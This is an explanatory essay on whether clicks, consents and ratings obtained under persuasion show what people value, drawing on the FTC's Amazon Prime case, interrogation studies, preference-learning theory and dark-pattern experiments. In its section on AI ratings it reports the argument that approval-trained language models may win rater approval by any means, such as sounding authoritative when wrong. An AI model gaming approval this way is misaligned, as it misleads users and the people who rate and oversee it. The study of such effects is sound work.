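# Can Responses to Persuasion Show What People Value?

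## What is the difference between responding to persuasion and valuing something?

Persuasion means influencing what other people believe, want or do. Advertisers, charities, political campaigns and software designers all practise it, and many record responses such as clicks, purchases, consents, donations and ratings. Economists, companies and AI developers then use these records as evidence of what people want. But people may respond because they value the thing on offer or because the persuasion was effective, and the record usually looks the same either way.

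A subscriber might set out to cancel a plan but, before the cancellation goes through, see a list of everything she will lose. Below the list is a button marked "keep my plan", and she clicks it.

Amazon ran a process much like this for Prime, its paid membership, from 2016 until about April 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued, and its *Complaint* (2023) describes each page. Members first saw a summary of the Prime services they had used, with links to start shopping or watching, above three buttons: "Remind Me Later", "Continue to Cancel" and "Keep My Benefits". A second page offered other ways to pay, some of them cheaper. A third had five options, and only the last, "End Now", cancelled the membership at once. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), cancelling took six clicks across four pages, while joining took one or two.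 Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that Amazon settled without admitting guilt and said it works "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling simple.

Such a click is hard to interpret because the same screen can inform people and also obstruct them. In its original complaint, the FTC states that Amazon designed the pages to tell people about the benefits they would lose and the other ways they could pay. In the next paragraph, it alleges that the pages stop many people who intend to cancel.

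### Four explanations of one click

Why might the subscriber have clicked "keep my plan"? There are at least four possibilities.

1. She already valued the plan. Perhaps she opened the account page in a moment of irritation over a charge, and would have turned back at any confirmation screen, even one that only asked whether she was sure. The list of benefits made no difference.
2. She learned something relevant. A student might discover on the second page that Prime has a student discount. Her aims are what they were before, and she now knows a better way to meet them.
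3. The screen changed what she wants. She knew every fact on it already, but seeing the benefits laid out as losses made her want to hold on to them, and the wish outlasts the visit.
4. She gave in, or misread the button. After the second "Continue to Cancel" she may have run out of patience. Or she may have misunderstood: one screenshot in the complaint has a line about seven remaining days of benefits, and a hurried reader could take "Keep My Benefits" for a way to use up those days and then leave.

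This misreading can happen in practice. The *Stipulated Final Order* (2025), which ended the lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, counted customers who "inadvertently" took an offer to stay as people who had tried and failed to cancel.

The company's database might hold an account number, a time and the word "keep". That row fits all four explanations and mixtures of them, and one can turn into another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that behaviour often leads to a preference. A subscriber who stayed by mistake in January may start watching the films and be glad to pay for them by June.

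The explanations differ in what the subscriber would have done on a different screen and how she regards the choice later, neither of which is recorded in the data row. If she already valued the plan, she stays whatever the screen looks like. If she learned of a discount, she stays on any screen that mentions it, whatever the type size. A subscriber whose wants changed stays only because of this presentation, but she doesn't object when the next bill arrives, whereas one who misread the button does.

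### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

A persuasion attempt is a message or design meant to make one particular response more likely, by any means from good argument to trickery. Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest attempts, but the broad sense is more useful here because an observer who has only the response often cannot tell whether the attempt was honest. The push is the part of the message or interface that someone added to make that response more likely. In the subscriber's case, the plan is the offer, and the list of losses, the repeated buttons and the warning icons are the push.

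Susceptibility is how much a person's response changes when the push changes and the thing on offer does not. It is a different thing from gullibility. Someone who stays because the screen told her of a real discount is, by this definition, susceptible to the screen, and sensibly so. Endorsement is a person's considered approval of a choice, given an understanding of the options and of how the choice came about. The subscriber endorses her click if, knowing what the screen was for and what it did to her, she still thinks she chose well. (Whether such approval counts when the persuasion itself produced it is something on which theories of endorsement differ.)

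A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters choices, without removing any option or changing the incentives much. The standard example is the default on a form. A dark pattern is an interface that confuses, obstructs or manipulates users into choices that serve its designer. The FTC alleged that Amazon's pages used several types, including obstruction, or adding needless steps to put people off, and misdirection, in this case using colour and animation to draw attention to the buttons for staying subscribed. A pre-ticked box can be both a nudge and a dark pattern, because a nudge is defined by its method, regardless of whose interests it serves.

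Manipulation is harder to define. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions, most of them written with human manipulators in mind, and found that they draw on four criteria. Incentive means that the influencer gains from the change in the other person. For an AI system, they take intent to mean that its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how to reach some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the influence works. Harm, on one account they discuss, means that the person would have been better off on balance without the influence.

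There is no agreement on whether a definition of manipulation needs intent or harm. Some philosophers require a deliberate aim to exploit a weakness, while another holds that recklessness about the means is enough. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the question of harm with organ donation forms. Making donation the default greatly increases registrations because changing a default takes effort. One can see this as beneficial manipulation, or as still harmful because it bypasses deliberation. Whether a statement is true also does not settle whether it is manipulative. For example, a person who wants to keep someone off a plane can recite recent crashes that really happened.

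They think covertness is the most likely requirement. They argue that influence a person knows about and meaningfully assents to is persuasion, while influence she knows about but doesn't assent to is coercion. The worn-out subscriber doesn't fit this scheme well. She can see that the company wants her to stay, and she gives up without assenting. Yet the definition of coercion they adopt requires the coercer to leave only one acceptable option, and the cancel button was still there.

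This dispute matters less here because whether a push was manipulative and whether the response to it is informative are separate questions. Even if the donation default is benign, a registration under it reveals little about a person who never touched the box. And if a subscriber would have kept her plan on any screen, her choice accurately reflects her preference even if the screen she saw was manipulative.

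### Preferences, values and what choices reveal

A preference ranks one option over another. A value is something a person treats as important across many choices and can offer as a reason for them, such as thrift or loyalty. Either can change without the other. A thrifty subscriber prefers to cancel at one price and to stay at a lower one, and her thrift explains both preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about values and can serve as proxies for them.

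Much technical work treats preferences as if they were values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The exact figures deserve some caution because the sample came from work published between 2016 and 2024 that cites four well-known papers, and the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. They agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences.

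The practice of inferring values from behavior comes from economics, where revealed preference is the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. The assumption is practical because choices are observable and people can misreport their wishes. But in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) objects that it is unclear why such preferences should have authority over what an AI system does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a person may click a link even if doing so neither benefits her nor reflects her values.

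Franklin and colleagues also cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot establish both what an agent wants and how rational the agent is without adding normative assumptions to the observations. The click on "keep my plan" could come from a careful reasoner who wants the plan or from a careless one who wants to leave. To read it as a preference, the observer has to assume something about her competence at that moment, which dark patterns are designed to lower.

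Value learning in AI relies on the same assumption. It means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. A music service uses a simple version when it chooses the next song based on what a listener has already played. Chatbot developers use a more elaborate version called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a scoring model to those picks, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Smart and colleagues trace this method to revealed preference theory, with the raters' picks taking the place of the consumer's purchases.

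### Three kinds of data

Advertising and headline tests are the simplest case. A publisher shows two headlines for the same article to randomly chosen groups of readers and keeps the one that gets more clicks. Because the article is the same, the difference in clicks measures how susceptible readers are, on average, to the headline. It does not measure how much they value the article, although a headline can win because it describes the article better. Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, can learn from clicks similarly. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that clickbait spreads partly because these systems learn which features attract clicks, though they allow that other forces contribute. They also note that platforms have had to deliberately rank clickbait lower, which suggests that clicks alone don't establish what readers want.

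Consent and subscription logs may not show what a person thought she was choosing. According to the FTC, the button that enrolled customers in Prime on one mobile checkout page read "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery with Prime", and the sentence about automatic renewal was further down, out of view. Visitors who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper streaming service, could press "Start your free trial" and become members of Prime as a whole. The log would show a new Prime member in each case. Some of these people were choosing a membership, but others, if the allegations are right, thought they were choosing two-day delivery or Prime Video.

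When people rate AI replies, it is also hard to separate the persuasion from what they are rating. The subscriber's plan exists independently of the screen that promotes it, but a chatbot's confident tone is part of the reply that the rater is judging. Carroll and colleagues argue that training on approval probably gives a system an incentive to win approval by any available means. As a possible example, they note that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because authoritative wording led raters to approve of false answers, but they do not test this explanation.

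Asking people directly is an alternative to all three, but platforms have had little reason to prefer it. According to Franklin and colleagues, recommender systems that used people's stated ratings fell out of favour because they predicted behaviour less well. Predicting behaviour is a poor test of whether a system has identified what people value, because clicks made under persuasion may predict later clicks under the same persuasion very well, whatever the person values.

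### One person or a population?

When someone responds as a persuader hoped, what can an observer infer about what people value? Does the inference apply to that person, or to the population of people exposed to the same persuasion?

A change in a group's behaviour can reveal little about what any one member values. Inverse's *Are You Sure?* relays a Business Insider report, based on internal Amazon documents, that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after a new cancellation process began. If the process caused the whole fall, about 14 of every 100 members who would otherwise have cancelled in that period did not. A before-and-after comparison at a single point is weak evidence for that assumption. Even if it holds, the figure shows that the pages changed what some members did, but it does not distinguish those members from the ones who would have stayed whatever pages they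 saw. Nor does it show whether they learned something, came to want the plan, or gave up, and some may have cancelled a month later. How far one member's click to keep the plan should shift an observer's estimate of what that member values depends on how often people who do not value the plan click too.

It can be unclear which population AI ratings describe. Only 29 of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read gave the number of raters, and the pools were usually smaller than 100 people. They quote an influential 2022 paper in which OpenAI acknowledged that its model learned the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

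In the Amazon settlement, the parties had to try to make the inference about individuals on a very large scale. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or deferred cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. Their clicks did not show which of them to repay, so the parties used other evidence. Under the order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, people who had joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve months received automatic refunds. Others, including those who had tried and failed to cancel, could claim if they had used no more than ten and confirmed what had happened to them. Fast delivery that a customer would have had free anyway did not count as a benefit.

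Low use is a sensible but imperfect sign that someone did not want a membership. A person can value having fast delivery available but seldom need it, and an unwilling member can use benefits without noticing that she is a member. AARP, the American association for older people, reports that an expanded round of refunds has since raised the limit to cover customers who used up to 20 benefits.

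## How much does agreement reveal when someone has tried to produce it?

Agreement is evidence that a person values something only to the extent that people who value it agree more often than people who do not. Persuasion can make both groups agree more often. If it raises the rate of agreement proportionally more among people who do not value the thing, each "yes" is weaker evidence that the person values it.

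Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds of valuing it after a "yes" = odds before × (rate of "yes" among valuers ÷ rate of "yes" among everyone else)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the number by which a "yes" multiplies the odds. A ratio of 16 makes the odds 16 times higher, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, so the answer provides no evidence.

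### A worked example

Suppose a company offers a product to 1,000 people, 200 of whom value it. (People value things to different degrees, but treating it as yes or no simplifies the arithmetic.) When the offer is neutral, 80% of those 200 accept, and so do 5% of the other 800, perhaps out of curiosity or by mistake. That makes 160 acceptances from people who value the product and 40 from people who don't, so someone who accepts has an 80% chance of valuing it. The formula gives the same result, since multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio of 16 (80 ÷ 5) gives odds of 4 to 1.

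Now the company adds a countdown timer and a hard-to-find decline button. Acceptance rises to 95% among valuers and 50% among the others. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.9, and the chance that a person who accepts also values the product falls to 190 in 590, or about 32%.

| | Neutral offer | Strong push |
|---|---|---|
| Valuers who accept | 160 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Others who accept | 40 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
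| Share of accepters who value the product | 80% | 32% |
| Share of refusers who value the product | 5% | 2.4% |

A refusal is stronger evidence that someone doesn't value the product when they have been pushed to accept it. Under the neutral offer, 800 people refuse, and 40 of them (5%) value the product. Under the push, only 410 refuse, and 10 of them (about 2.4%) value it.

The company's sales report would show acceptances almost tripling, from 200 to 590, but 360 of the 390 extra acceptances come from people who do not value the product. An analyst who kept applying the neutral rates would estimate that each accepter has an 80% chance of valuing the product, when the actual chance is 32%.

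This asymmetry depends on the push having more effect on people who don't value the product than on those who do. Here it multiplied the acceptance rate by ten in the first group and by less than 1.2 in the second. A clear product demonstration might instead raise acceptance from 80% to 96% among people who value the product and leave it at 5% among the others. Someone who accepted would then have an 83% chance of valuing the product, and someone who refused would have about a 1% chance, so both answers would be more informative than under the neutral offer.

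A push makes a refusal stronger evidence that someone doesn't value the product only if it removes a larger share of valuers' refusals than of non-valuers'. In the example, it removed three-quarters of valuers' refusals and just under half of non-valuers'. If the push were so strong that 80% of non-valuers gave in, 10 valuers and 160 non-valuers would still refuse. Someone who refused would then be slightly more likely to value the product than someone who refused the neutral offer. Refusals are also weaker evidence if some valuers refuse because the pressure annoys them.

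The calculation requires two figures that observers rarely have. The first is the share of people who already valued the product. If it were 60% instead of 20%, an acceptance under the same strong push would imply a 74% chance that the person valued the product. The second is how often people who don't value it accept anyway. If they accepted the neutral offer 10% of the time instead of 5%, the chance that someone who accepted that offer valued the product would drop from 80% to 67%.

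Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, study a related quantity called the backward persuasion rate. It is, among people who agreed after a message, the share who would not have agreed without it. Observers can estimate it without knowing who values what. If the neutral offer stands in for no message, the rate in the example is 390 in 590, or 66%, assuming the push put nobody off. If it did put some people off, 66% is a minimum.

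The rate measures the effect of the push, which differs from what people value. In the example, 30 of the 390 people who accepted because of the push do value the product, and 40 people who do not value it would have accepted without the push.

### What confessions show

Companies seldom know who values a product, so they cannot check calculations like these. Researchers can check similar calculations in interrogation experiments because they know who is guilty. A confession corresponds to the "yes", and being guilty corresponds to valuing the product.

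Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) pooled 29 such experiments in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*. In a common design, an accomplice of the researchers tempts some participants to cheat on a task, and an interviewer then accuses both those who cheated and those who did not. Accusatorial questioning presumes guilt and may exaggerate the evidence or play down the offence. It roughly tripled the odds of a false confession compared with simply asking (odds ratio 3.03, 95% interval 1.83 to 5.02). The pooled figures imply an odds ratio of only about 1.3 for true confessions. Pressure therefore mostly affected the innocent, as the push in the example mostly affected non-valuers.

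Interviewers who instead built rapport and asked for a full account raised the odds of a true confession by a factor of about 2.4, with no significant change in false confessions. Like the product demonstration, this approach influences people and also makes their "yes" better evidence.

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) found in *Investigating true and false confessions within a novel experimental paradigm* that playing down the offence and offering a deal each increased both true and false confessions. They concluded that both tactics appear to reduce a confession's "diagnostic value". In an experiment by Kassin and Kiechel, which Catlin and colleagues include, participants were accused of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, though none of them had pressed it. When they worked slowly and nobody claimed to have seen them press it, 35% signed a confession. When they worked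 fast and a false witness claimed to have seen them, all of them signed, so a signature under those conditions could not be evidence of guilt.

Most participants in these studies were American college students facing minor accusations, and according to the review, publication bias may have affected the results. The effects may be larger or smaller in shops or on websites.

### Adding the push to a model of choice

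Economists and computer scientists often describe a yes-or-no choice with a formula for its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. A simple version with a push is:

log-odds(yes) = b(u + s·p)

Here u is how much the person values the offer compared with declining it, p is the strength of the push, and s is her susceptibility. The number b measures how closely her choices follow the total. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and when b is very high she almost always takes whichever option the total favours.

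Suppose b is 1 and someone accepts an offer half the time at the only push level observed, p = 1. The log-odds are zero, so u + s must be zero. She may dislike the offer but be easily swayed by pressure (u = −3, s = 3). She may be indifferent to the offer and unaffected by pressure (u = 0, s = 0). Or she may mildly like the offer but resent the pressure (u = 1, s = −1). More data at the same push level would give a more precise estimate of her acceptance rate but would not distinguish these cases.

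Varying the push helps the observer estimate susceptibility. If she accepts about 5% of the time at p = 0, her log-odds rise from about −3 there to zero at p = 1, so s is 3. (Strictly, b times s is 3, since the observer can always rescale the units.) For the invented product, the log-odds rise by about 2.9 for non-valuers and 1.6 for valuers, so the example assumed that non-valuers were nearly twice as susceptible. Equal susceptibility would still have made acceptance weaker evidence of valuing the product, because an equal rise in log-odds multiplies a small acceptance rate by more than a large one.

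The observer still has to decide which level of push counts as zero. For any number c,

u + s·p = (u + s·c) + s·(p − c)

The right-hand side describes the same behaviour but moves the zero point to c, which shifts the person's value too. The neutral cancellation page could be one that cancels immediately, one that asks "are you sure?", or one that also lists cheaper plans. These choices all predict the same clicks but assign different values to the person above. She dislikes the offer if the observer treats p = 0 as neutral, is indifferent if p = 1 is neutral, and likes it if a still stronger push is neutral.

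A version of this problem arises in search engines, where people click on results partly for their relevance and partly for their position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a model that adds a relevance term to a position term in the same way. If each result only ever appears in one position, infinitely many splits between the two terms fit the clicks equally well. Moving results between positions, or showing similar results in different positions, leaves only one constant undetermined, which engineers fix by convention, for example by setting the top position's effect to zero.

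That convention is harmless for search because adding the same constant to every result leaves their order unchanged. It is less safe for persuasion because whether someone values a product at all depends on where zero is. If people differ in susceptibility, moving zero can also change who seems to value the product more. For example, someone with u = −1 and s = 3 ranks below someone with u = 0 and s = 1 when p = 0 is neutral, but above them when p = 1 is neutral.

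One might treat the least pressured setting as neutral. *A Model of Justification* (2020), a theory of people who limit themselves to choices they can justify, uses this kind of comparison. It assumes that a person who chooses anonymously comes closer to her true preference than one who must announce the choice to ethically conscious peers, but it does not assume that anonymity removes every constraint. Comparing choices across presentations can therefore narrow down a preference, but only with assumptions about how each presentation affects the choice.

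### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The push model can separate value from influence because they already have different roles in its formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without such a formula. Franklin and colleagues cite this result as published in 2018.

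A person can be modelled as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. Suppose an observer knew what she would do in every situation, which is unrealistic. Any reward function could still be hers, because some planner would produce her behaviour from it. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

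No behaviour can rule out three absurd accounts of a subscriber who clicks "keep my plan". She might want nothing and simply act as she does. She might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does. Or she might want to do the opposite and fail every time.

Their less absurd example is Alice, who calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he must hold an even better hand. These goals are exact opposites, but each leads to the same call when paired with a different way of judging the cards.

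When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists normally prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. The absurd accounts do well on this measure because a few extra lines of code can build them from any program that reproduces the behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible account also gives another account of the same behaviour, whose program is almost exactly as long. A preference for short programs therefore gives little reason to believe that someone wants a thing rather than its opposite.

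They also conjecture that the sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is. This is the weakest step in their argument. If the brain process that produces human behaviour contains something like wants and errors, the shortest program for that behaviour might have to describe them. The sensible account would then be among the simplest, though this objection doesn't affect the mirror image.

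In an appendix, they apply the same framework to manipulative advertising. A person acts differently after seeing an advert. She may have been rational throughout and now want the advertised product, or her wants may never have changed and the advert overrode her behaviour. Both accounts fit everything she does. They define overriding as putting someone where her behaviour serves her reward function badly, so identifying it requires already knowing her reward function. They add that there is "no natural zero or default", so even failing to help someone become perfectly rational counts as overriding her. This is a more general form of the problem of the neutral push.

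Behaviour can still be evidence despite the theorem. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as an error. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set from which an observer could infer the rest.

### Modelling specific mistakes

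An earlier approach, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), builds in some of those assumptions. The paper begins with someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that treats her smoking as a preference plus random noise could predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values.

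Their remedy is to describe particular mistakes mathematically and infer them together with the preferences. They model false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. A person who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Only some of the simulated people foresee that they will give in to temptation. Apart from these mistakes, the simulated people choose by a rule that, for two options, reduces to the formula above without its push term.

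The test case is a small map with restaurants. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Beth, who knows that she would be tempted too, takes a longer route to the café. In one set of three walks, the same person ends up at a donut shop twice and at the café once, by the long route. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. A model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense only if she was avoiding the temptation of donuts.

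This kind of model can handle false beliefs in a similar way. If a noodle shop is closed but the walker may not know it, her route could still mean that she was heading there. For the subscriber who misread "Keep My Benefits", the model could include the possibility that she wanted to leave but misunderstood the button.

The evidence for the method is modest. Evans and colleagues had no record of true preferences to check against, so they compared the model with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. That is close to the model's figure but also compatible with an even split. The agreement mainly shows that the model's assumptions about temptation match the judges'. The researchers list finding a better standard as a priority.

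Still, this is a good, if limited, answer to the theorem. Nobody needs to infer values from behaviour without any assumptions, and it is much safer to assume that people sometimes give in to nearby temptations than that they always choose what they value.

### When someone else causes the mistake

In the restaurant example, nobody placed the donut shop to catch Alice. The inference worked because she could take a route that avoided the shop, and once she did. If the donut chain opened a branch outside her front door and every walk ended there, the record would fit both someone who loves donuts and someone who would rather eat at the café but can't resist the donuts. A model that accounts for temptation would at least leave both explanations open, which is better than confidently inferring a love of donuts. But the chain would have removed the evidence needed to choose between them, much as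 a company does when it shows every member the same cancellation page.

Induced mistakes also change over time, because designers can test new pages and drop those that stop working, while users learn to recognise old tricks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error, including Evans's, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. If it changes, an error model fitted to responses to last year's page may be wrong about how people respond to the current one.

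Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any simple model of how wants produce behaviour will be wrong to some degree. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred wants. Targeting may make this worse. Hager and colleagues find that an imperfect click model does most harm when its errors are correlated with where the system places each result. A company could create the same kind of correlation by saving its strongest persuasion for the customers most likely to leave.

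Induced mistakes are in one respect easier to study than natural ones. Evans and colleagues had to infer the strength of temptation from a few walks, whereas a company knows which page each customer saw and can assign pages at random. It can use its records to estimate susceptibility quite accurately, at least on average. An outside researcher who has only the clicks lacks this advantage, and even the company must decide which page counts as neutral.

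Persuasion can also change how people experience a product after they choose it, and their choices may not show that this has happened. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but a user sees 40% of its failures as successes. To her it seems to succeed 70% of the time, and she chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if it really succeeded that often. The paper proves that no amount of data on her choices can distinguish the two cases. In its simulations, classifiers trained on those choices did no better than guessing.

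They then let the observer make an option fail repeatedly. This exposes users whose bias grows with their confidence, because they stay with the option after an unbiased user would have left. The test took 16 to 27 rounds in simulations, and they note that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for them. The test can also miss a fixed distortion that does not depend on what the user already believes. It is still unknown which interventions would detect a fixed distortion that makes failures look like successes, as a persuasive brand might. In the simulations, an observer who could see the actual results as well as the choices did learn to tell biased users from unbiased ones.

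## How far can manipulative design change choices?

In one experiment with American adults, changing only the screens on which people could decline an offer nearly quadrupled the share who accepted it. Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) found that researchers broadly agree that dark patterns change behaviour but report effects of very different sizes.

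Helpful designs change behaviour just as manipulative ones do, so a change in behaviour alone does not show that people chose against what they value. To investigate whether they did, researchers have varied the price of an offer and compared people's choices with values they stated beforehand.

### A false enrolment

The near-quadrupling comes from Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Their 1,963 participants, a census-weighted sample, thought they were taking a survey about privacy. After about ten minutes of questions, participants waited while software supposedly calculated their "privacy propensity score". The researchers then told all of them that they cared unusually strongly about privacy and had therefore been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month, and they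 could cancel at any time. To make the sign-up believable, the researchers said they had worked out each person's postal address. They explained at the end that the plan did not exist.

What people had to do to decline depended on the group to which chance had assigned them:

- The control group saw one screen with two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline".
- The mild group saw "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, and "Other options". Anyone who chose other options then had to pick between "I do not want to protect my data or credit history" and signing up after all. Those who still declined had to give a reason. They could write their own or choose from a list that included "My credit rating is already bad".
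- The aggressive group saw the same first two screens, followed by up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. Next, a question asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline, and the answers were "No, cancel" and "Yes". Choosing "No, cancel" accepted the plan. The request for a reason came last.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 73 of 644 (11.3%) | 155 of 600 (25.8%) | 217 of 518 (41.9%) |
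| Accepted, counting dropouts as refusals | 11.3% | 25% | 37% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = completely free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild rate was 2.28 times the control rate, an increase of 128%, which Luguri and Strahilevitz mistakenly call a 228% increase. The aggressive rate was 3.71 times the control rate.

The main figures leave out people who quit the survey partway through the dark patterns, nine in the mild group and 65 in the aggressive group. Most of them probably did not want the plan, since they gave up their payment by quitting when they could have accepted it with one click. Counting them as refusals puts acceptance in the aggressive group at 37%, which is likely the fairer figure.

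The first screen produced 117 of the 155 acceptances in the mild group and 141 of the 217 in the aggressive group. It used a preselected button and the word "recommended", both common on real websites, so the large effect did not depend on the more extreme screens. The screens cannot be compared fairly with one another, however, because the most easily swayed people had accepted before the later screens appeared.

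Even the control group's 11.3% probably overstates how many people wanted the plan. Luguri and Strahilevitz give two reasons. Participants believed they already had the plan, and people tend to dislike losing what they have. The first six months were also free, and people may be too optimistic about remembering to cancel. The survey had also made participants think about privacy, but the researchers were unsure whether this raised or lowered acceptance. If at most 11.3% wanted the plan, most people who accepted it in each of the other two groups would have declined on the plain screen.

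The control screen also shows how hard it is to find a neutral setting. It offered two equal buttons, but only after telling people that they were already enrolled. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a set of slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz later proposed a rule of symmetry, under which a company that asks "are you sure?" when people decline should also ask when they accept. This gives an observer a reasonable definition of neutral, but not a unique one, because one click each way and three clicks each way are both symmetrical.

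### Signs that a company would miss

In this experiment, people who accepted the plan reported much the same mood in all three groups. Only those who declined were more irritated by the aggressive screens. Surveying new subscribers about their mood would therefore not have shown the company whether the screens had led people to accept a plan they did not want.

Records of acceptance could also mislead a company about which customers want a product. In the control group, education was not significantly related to acceptance. In the mild group, less educated people accepted more often, even after the researchers controlled for income, age, gender and race. An analyst with only the mild group's records might conclude that less educated people care more about identity theft, when the difference seems to come from how they responded to the screens.

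Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) added a second experiment, with 3,777 people, to the published version of their article. Each person saw between zero and three dark patterns. Some patterns changed the buttons, for example by preselecting "accept". Others changed the message, for example by claiming that only three trial memberships were left or by putting the price in small grey type at the bottom of the page.

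Education had a different effect this time. Strahilevitz reports that on the plain screen, 7.2% of people with no more than a high school diploma accepted, compared with 17.8% of those with a degree. With dark patterns, the figures were 17.8% and 22%, so the gap between the groups shrank by more than half. This result may not hold for other products, since Schaffner and colleagues found that personal characteristics are rarely linked significantly to the effects of dark patterns.

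The second experiment also measured whether people knew what they had agreed to, which ordinary records cannot show. After making their choice, half the participants faced a further question that began "Would you prefer not to decline". Answering yes meant accepting the plan, and 33.4% answered yes. When the researchers asked them afterwards, only half of them said they had accepted. The other half had enrolled without realising it, so their acceptance is no evidence that they wanted the plan. Mood was again a poor guide, since people who saw the price in small grey type were in a significantly better mood than those who saw it plainly.

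### Price as a test of value

If people accept a plan because they value it at more than its price, some of them should decline when the price rises. Someone who would pay up to $5 a month should take the plan at $2.99 and refuse it at $8.99. If the acceptance rate stays the same after a large price rise, either nobody values the plan at an amount between the two prices or people are not weighing the plan against its price.

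Tripling the price made no significant difference overall or in any of the three groups. Strahilevitz, a law professor, had predicted that fewer people would accept at the higher price and that people would resist the dark patterns better. Luguri, a psychologist, had doubted this.

In the second experiment, 19.8% accepted at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99 (p = 0.09). Even if that difference is real, more than quadrupling the price reduced acceptance by only about an eighth. The mild screens in the first experiment raised the log-odds of acceptance by about 1.0, while the extra $30 a month in the second lowered them by about 0.17. By this calculation, the mild screens had the same effect as a discount of roughly $180 a month, though the plan cost at most $8.99. The calculation combines two experiments and is very rough, but it is very unlikely that a preselected button and an extra screen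 made the plan worth that much more to anyone.

There are several other reasons why the price might not have mattered:

- The free trial may have been what people wanted. In the second experiment, where it lasted one month, 73.7% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel when it ended. (Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would have done so.) For someone who is sure to cancel, the monthly price is irrelevant and accepting can be quite sensible.
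- A higher price may have made the plan seem better. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that six free months of an expensive service could feel like a bigger gift than six free months of a cheap one, which would offset the higher bill later.
- People may not have noticed the price. This is less likely for the control group in the first experiment because, according to Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*, the plain screen showed the cost in bold.
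- They may not have believed that they would have to pay. The researchers never asked for a card number, and the offer arrived at the end of a survey. If many participants took it for a fiction, the dark patterns might also work less well in a real shop.

The test was weakest in the control group, where the result would have been most useful. If that group was split evenly between the two prices, about 320 people saw each one. With so few people, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference in acceptance rates only if it was at least about seven percentage points, which is large compared with the overall rate of 11.3%. People on the plain screen may therefore have responded to price without the test detecting it.

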